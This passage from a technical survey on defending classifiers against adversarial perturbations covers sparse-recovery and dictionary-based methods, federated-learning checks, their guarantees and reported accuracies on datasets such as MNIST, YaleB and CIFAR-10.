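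On the graph dataset Cora, with two parties and a feature-flipping attack, accuracy was 20.5% without a defence, 53.0% when the server discarded the false block and 70.8% when the server replaced it. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 70.9%, because the method always treats one party as malicious. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the check. An attacker who did know could avoid detection by sending honest blocks during the check and false ones afterwards.

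### What each method assumes and returns

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPur | Clean vectors differ enough outside any q blocks, and the search finds the global minimum | Recovery within a known distance, if the assumptions hold | Features and label |
| VFLIP and RIP | Fewer than half the parties are false, and honest blocks predict one another | None | Rebuilt features and label |
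| Randomised ablation | Most small subsets of blocks reveal the label | A tolerated number of false blocks for each prediction, with chosen confidence | Label |
| Feature partition aggregation | Most parties can predict the label alone, and training labels are correct | A tolerated number of false parties for each prediction | Label |
| Split-MoPE | One party is trusted, and bad parties are already useless in training | None | Label and the weight of each expert |
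| Shapley check | One attacker, who does not know about the labelled test | None | Replacement block and label |
| Hardware audit | Secure hardware, an honest coordinator and authentic original data | A known chance of detecting tampering above a certain rate | Evidence of tampering |

Of the methods described here, only the two voting methods let a server calculate a guarantee for an individual prediction without verifying a condition on the clean set. They guarantee that the attack did not change the label, which may still be wrong. A server that needs the features themselves, for example to estimate where a vehicle is, needs some form of recovery, because voting only produces a label.

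A server could also combine the two approaches, using purified features for its main prediction and a vote among single-party models as a check. If the vote gives the same label by a large enough margin, the vote's certificate covers that label even if purification failed. If the labels differ or the margin is small, the server could withhold the prediction or ask for more data.

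## Perturbations that touch every coordinate

Most attacks on image classifiers change every pixel slightly, so counting changed pixels or blocks does not help the server. But some of these perturbations are sparse when the server describes them as combinations of patterns. Suppose an attacker adds faint vertical stripes to an image of 784 pixels. All 784 entries of e may be nonzero, but if the server has a list of patterns that includes those stripes, it can describe e with one number, the strength of the stripes. Researchers call such a list a dictionary and write it as a matrix whose columns are the patterns. A vector is sparse in the dictionary if it is a weighted sum of only a few columns.

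### Faces with corrupted pixels

An early use of this idea was a face-recognition method that Wright and colleagues published in 2009. As *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* (2011) explains, the method uses two kinds of patterns: training photographs of everyone the system knows, and images of single pixels. A new photograph b then has the form

b = Ax + e,

where the columns of A are the training photographs, x contains their weights and e contains the errors in individual pixels. The server looks for the x and e with the smallest total ℓ1 norm. It then rebuilds the face from one person's photographs at a time and chooses the person whose photographs leave the smallest residual.

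Here x must be sparse as well as the error, unlike in the subspace methods described earlier, where only the error had to be. Photographs of one person under different lighting lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but photographs of hundreds of people could be combined to reproduce almost any image, including a corrupted one. *Fast L1-Minimization Algorithms For Robust Face Recognition* (2010) notes that with C people, only about 1/C of the weights should be nonzero, and that the largest weights identify the person in the picture.

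In *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (2008), the method recognised faces almost perfectly even with more than 60% of the pixels corrupted. This does not contradict the limit of one half, because the corruption was random, not coordinated.

Critics argued that there was no good reason to expect a new photograph to be a weighted sum of old ones, and that least squares could replace the ℓ1 norm. The first criticism is harder to dismiss, because the model applies to well-aligned photographs taken from the front, and a picture of a turned head is not a weighted sum of such photographs. Least squares may be an adequate replacement when the photographs are clean, but it spreads a large error in a few pixels over the whole estimate.

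### Waves with corrupted pixels

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, used waves instead of training photographs. A cosine transform, the calculation behind JPEG compression, writes an image of n pixels as a sum of n wave patterns, and in most natural images a few of these waves contain most of the information. Bafna and colleagues assume that k waves describe the clean image well and that the attacker changes at most t pixels, by any amount. Their algorithm uses hard thresholding on both parts and repeats two steps:

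1. Subtract the current estimate of the perturbation from the received image, and keep the k strongest waves of the result.
2. Subtract the current estimate of the image from the received image, and treat the t largest differences as the perturbation.

The classifier trains on images that contain only their k strongest waves, since that is what it will receive after the correction.

This works because a sum of a few waves cannot be concentrated in a few pixels. If the square of every entry of the transform is at most c/n, then any t pixels contain at most a share ckt/n of the squared length of an image made of k waves. A large change to a few pixels therefore looks very different from a change to the image itself. Bafna and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered waves is at most proportional to

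√(kt/n)

times the length of the part of the image that the k waves leave out. The size of the corrupted pixels does not appear in this bound.

The number of tolerable corruptions is roughly proportional to n/k, and no algorithm can improve on this in general. For example, a signal of 784 numbers with a 1 in every 28th place and zeros elsewhere has 28 nonzero entries, and so does its Fourier transform. If the server accepts signals made of up to 28 waves, this signal and the all-zero signal are both clean. They differ in 28 places, so by the 2q rule the server cannot correct 14 corruptions.

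Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, found that the main theorem of Bafna and colleagues omits the condition that t be at most of the order of n/k, although a lemma in the proof includes it. They also worked out the constants. Their version of the guarantee requires

27ckt < n.

The constant c is at least 1 for any transform of this kind, so kt can be at most 29 for images of 784 pixels. Bafna and colleagues used k = 40 for MNIST and k = 35 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. With those settings, this guarantee does not cover even one corrupted pixel.

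Dhaliwal and Hambrook checked the guarantee on MNIST with k = 4 and random changes to at most three pixels. They also tested a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, after enlarging them from 32 × 32 to 125 × 125 pixels so that the guarantee would apply with k = 275. An attacker who changed one pixel before the enlargement would affect about 15 pixels afterwards, far more than the guarantee allows.

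The method nevertheless worked well in tests outside the guarantee. The table gives accuracy on clean images, on attacked images and after correction.

| Source | Dataset and attack | Clean | Attacked | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bafna and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Bafna and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, as few pixels as possible | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
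| Bafna and colleagues | MNIST, as few pixels as possible | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Bafna and colleagues | ImageNet, printed-style patch | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Dhaliwal and Hambrook | CIFAR-10, one pixel | 77.4% | 0.0% | 71.8% |
| Dhaliwal and Hambrook | CIFAR-10, about 18 pixels | 84.9% | 8.7% | 83.0% |

The patch covers too many pixels for the basic algorithm, but those pixels are adjacent, so Bafna and colleagues searched for a single corrupted block. Their program tries every square of a given size and selects the one whose removal leaves the image with the weakest waves.

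Bafna and colleagues tested only attacks that ignored the correction. In the tests where the attacker used as few pixels as possible, the server also knew how many pixels were corrupted. Bafna and colleagues thought it was unclear how anyone would attack through their algorithm, because it is not differentiable, and suggested random starting values as an extra precaution. But for a given choice of waves and pixels to keep, each round only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed numbers. An attacker can therefore compute a gradient through all the rounds, as with CoPur, and average it over several random starts. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which covers attacks designed for particular defences, includes this defence as a case study.

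### Why small changes to every pixel are different

Bafna and colleagues point out that no algorithm could give a comparable guarantee if the attacker can change every pixel by a small amount. The attacker could add a faint wave, and the result would still be an image made of a few waves, so the server could not distinguish the added wave from the original ones.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook proved bounds for attacks that change every coordinate, but these bounds grow with the perturbation. If the perturbation has Euclidean length at most η, the recovered image is guaranteed to be within 6η of the true one. The attacked image is already within η, so this guarantee is weaker than the one that holds without correction. Correction still helped in their experiments. When an attack changed each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 1.5% of the brightness range, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 7.4%,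 and correction raised it to 49.4%. The bound does not explain this improvement, and a stronger attack might remove it.

To separate a dense perturbation from an image, the server needs to know something about the perturbation besides its size.

### A dictionary of attacks

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, obtain this information by attacking their own classifier. They compute perturbations for many training images and store them as the columns of a second dictionary. Their model of an attacked image is

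x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a,

where D_s contains clean training images, D_a contains the stored perturbations, and c_s and c_a are lists of weights.

D_s has one block of columns for each class, and D_a has one block for each combination of class and attack type. The three attack types limit the perturbation's ℓ1 norm, ℓ2 norm or largest absolute entry (ℓ∞). For the ten digits of MNIST, this gives ten image blocks and 30 attack blocks, each with up to 200 columns. For an ℓ2 attack on an image of a seven, c_s should be nonzero only in the block for sevens, and c_a only in the block for ℓ2 attacks on sevens. The perturbation can change all 784 pixels and still be block-sparse in D_a.

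The server then solves

minimise Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖ + Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖, subject to x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.

This is the ℓ2,1 norm again, applied to the weights. In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow a small error in the equation. To save time, their program starts with no blocks, adds the image block and the attack block that best match the residual, and solves the problem again for the blocks chosen so far.

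The predicted class is the one whose image block, together with the estimated perturbation, leaves the smallest residual. The program then compares the attack blocks for that class in the same way to identify the attack type. Thaker and colleagues call this identification reverse engineering the attack. It was their main aim, and they present the improvement in robustness as secondary.

### Why a new attack might resemble stored ones

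The attack dictionary is useful only if a perturbation computed for a new image is a combination of perturbations computed for training images. Thaker and colleagues argue for this using the structure of ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region its outputs are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant:

f(x) = Pᵀx + q.

The matrix P has one column per class. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is P multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, so every gradient in the region is a linear combination of the columns of P. With ten classes, these gradients span at most ten dimensions, even though each has 784 entries. Gradients from training images in the same region can therefore be combined to give the gradient for a new image.

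Some training images must lie in the same region as the new image, and their gradients must point in enough different directions. The gradients in the region may span several directions and one image provides only one, so a single training image of the right class may not be enough, although Thaker and colleagues state that it is. They expect regions to be large enough because other researchers have trained ReLU networks to have large linear regions. The networks in their own experiments had ordinary training, which does not aim for large regions.

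The argument also fits some attack types better than others. A one-step ℓ2 attack is a multiple of the gradient, so combinations of gradients are enough. A one-step ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each entry, and the signs of a sum of gradients may not be a combination of the signs of each gradient. Suppose two training images have the gradients (3, 1, 1) and (−1, −2, 1). Their ℓ∞ attacks are multiples of (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and every combination of these has equal first and second entries. If the gradient for a new image is the sum of the two, (2, −1, 2), its attack is a multiple of (1, −1, 1), which no combination can produce. ℓ1 attacks have the same problem because the one-step version changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. The attacks in the experiments also took 100 or 200 steps, so they could cross from one region into another.

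### The condition for recovery

Even if the right blocks can reproduce the attacked image, the program might return a combination of wrong blocks with a lower objective value. Thaker and colleagues give a condition, based on two angles, that rules this out.

The covering radius γ measures how well the right image block and attack block cover all the directions they can produce together. It is the largest angle between any such direction and the right blocks. The angular distance θ is the smallest angle between any of those directions and the wrong blocks. The program identifies the correct class and attack type if

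γ < θ.

Suppose each block has one column, and the right image and attack columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). They span the horizontal plane. The direction they cover worst is halfway between them, 45° from each, so γ = 45°. A wrong column (0, 0.6, 0.8) makes an angle of about 53° with the plane and meets the condition, while (0, 0.8, 0.6) makes an angle of about 37° and does not. For blocks with more columns, the angles depend on how strongly each whole block aligns with a direction.

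The proof rescales the dictionaries and then compares the objective values for reproducing x′ with the right and wrong blocks. The right blocks can achieve a value of at most ‖x′‖/cos γ, while the wrong blocks give at least ‖x′‖/cos θ. If γ is smaller than θ, the right blocks achieve the smaller value.

Thaker and colleagues don't report these angles for their dictionaries, but counting dimensions suggests that the condition may fail for MNIST. An image block and an attack block have 200 columns each, so if all 400 columns are linearly independent, they span a space of 400 dimensions. Another pair, with a different class and attack type, spans another such space. Two 400-dimensional spaces inside a 784-dimensional space must share at least 16 dimensions, so some attacked images can be explained exactly by either pair. The condition can't then hold for both pairs, because it would require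 each explanation to have a lower objective value than the other. It could hold only if the columns in each pair of blocks spanned fewer than 400 dimensions.

### Results on faces and digits

Thaker and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on YaleB, a collection of photographs of 38 people under varying lighting. The figures below are averages over the three attack types.

| Method | YaleB | MNIST |
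|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 24.3% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks only | – | 73.6% |
| MSD, adversarial training against all three types | – | 67.8% |
| Image dictionary only | 70.3% | 68.3% |
| Image and attack dictionaries | 96.3% | 82.8% |
| Both dictionaries, with the network classifying the cleaned image | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Attack type identified correctly | 55.7% | 51.9% |

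The attack dictionary raised accuracy by 26 points on faces and by more than 14 on digits, compared with the image dictionary alone. It also made the cleaned images much more useful. With the image dictionary alone, the server could often find the right person without recovering the right image, and the face network classified the rebuilt images correctly only 2.3% of the time, about the same as guessing among 38 people.

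On MNIST, the dictionary method's average was about nine points higher than that of its best rival, a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Thaker and colleagues report an improvement of about 15 points over existing defences, but that is the margin over MSD, which had a lower average than the ℓ∞-trained network. Against ℓ∞ attacks, that network also did better than the dictionary method, scoring 90.3% to its 77.3%.

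The dictionary method classified 94% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99% for the undefended network. Letting the network classify the cleaned image brought accuracy on clean digits back to 99% and hardly changed accuracy under attack. Both datasets are small and unusually easy to describe with linear combinations, which is why Thaker and colleagues chose YaleB.

Identifying the attack type was harder than classifying the image, though random guessing would be right only a third of the time. On faces, the method identified 76% of ℓ2 attacks but only 39% of ℓ1 attacks. This fits the argument about gradients, which is most convincing for ℓ2. But on digits it identified 73.2% of ℓ∞ attacks and only 46% of ℓ2 attacks, so the argument cannot be the main explanation there. Stronger attacks were easier to identify, but they also made the digit harder to recognise.

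### Attacks outside the dictionary

Thaker and colleagues also tried three attack algorithms that they had not used to build the dictionary, one of the ℓ∞ type and two of the ℓ2 type. Average accuracy on MNIST was 82.9%, almost the same as for the familiar attacks, and the method identified the attack type in 65.7% of cases. Against both ℓ2 attacks, however, the image dictionary alone classified slightly better than the method with stored perturbations, with about 89% accuracy compared with 87%.

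These algorithms were not represented in the dictionary, but they still followed the gradients of the neural network. The method instead predicts the class from the dictionaries. An attacker who knew this would look for a small perturbation that made an image block of the wrong class fit better than one of the right class. Because the program is convex, solving it for any chosen set of blocks also shows how its minimum objective value changes with x′. The attacker can therefore compare these values for a right and a wrong explanation and move the image in the direction that favours the wrong one. Thaker and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

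The recovery condition would not protect the server, because it covers only perturbations that a single attack block can produce. This restriction is a much stronger assumption than a limit on the number of corrupted pixels or parties, because an attacker who can change every pixel does not have to use a combination of stored perturbations.

A guarantee against every small perturbation could instead use a limit on the size of each change. Suppose the attacker changes no pixel by more than ε, and clean images with different labels always differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. Then two clean images with different labels cannot both be within ε of the received image at every pixel, so only one label is possible. The 2q rule follows the same reasoning, but with the number of changes instead of their size. The server would not need an attack dictionary, but it would need an accurate description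 of clean images and a reliable way to search it.

### Replacing the image dictionary with a generator

In their 2023 paper, Thaker and colleagues kept the attack dictionary but replaced D_s c_s with the output G(z) of a generator to describe clean images better. The server first fits the generator to the attacked image as if there were no attack. It then runs the alternating algorithm described earlier, and the classifier receives the final G(z).

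| Dataset | Undefended network | Image dictionary | Generator | Attack type, image dictionary | Attack type, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.7% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.0% | 23.7% | 66.3% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 17.0% | 78.0% | 37.7% | 56.0% |

The first three columns of results give average accuracy under attack. On digits, the generator hardly changed accuracy but made the attack type much easier to identify, presumably because a closer match to the clean image gives a more accurate estimate of the perturbation. The image dictionary failed on the other two datasets. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and on Fashion-MNIST it identified the attack type no better than chance. Linear combinations of training images are therefore a poor description of images much more varied than aligned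 faces or digits.

The CIFAR-10 result comes from only 100 test images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. The undefended classifier was right on 96% of clean images, so the method recovered most of the lost accuracy. On this dataset the generator produces images of a chosen class, and the search usually ended at an image of the correct class even when it started from a random one. This suggests poor local minima were uncommon in these tests.

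Even with the generator, the method still depends on known attacks. On CIFAR-10 it identified fewer than half of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and Thaker and colleagues suspect this is because their classifier was a large convolutional network. They justify the attack dictionary only for fully connected networks that are linear within each region, and they leave extending it to other networks for future work.
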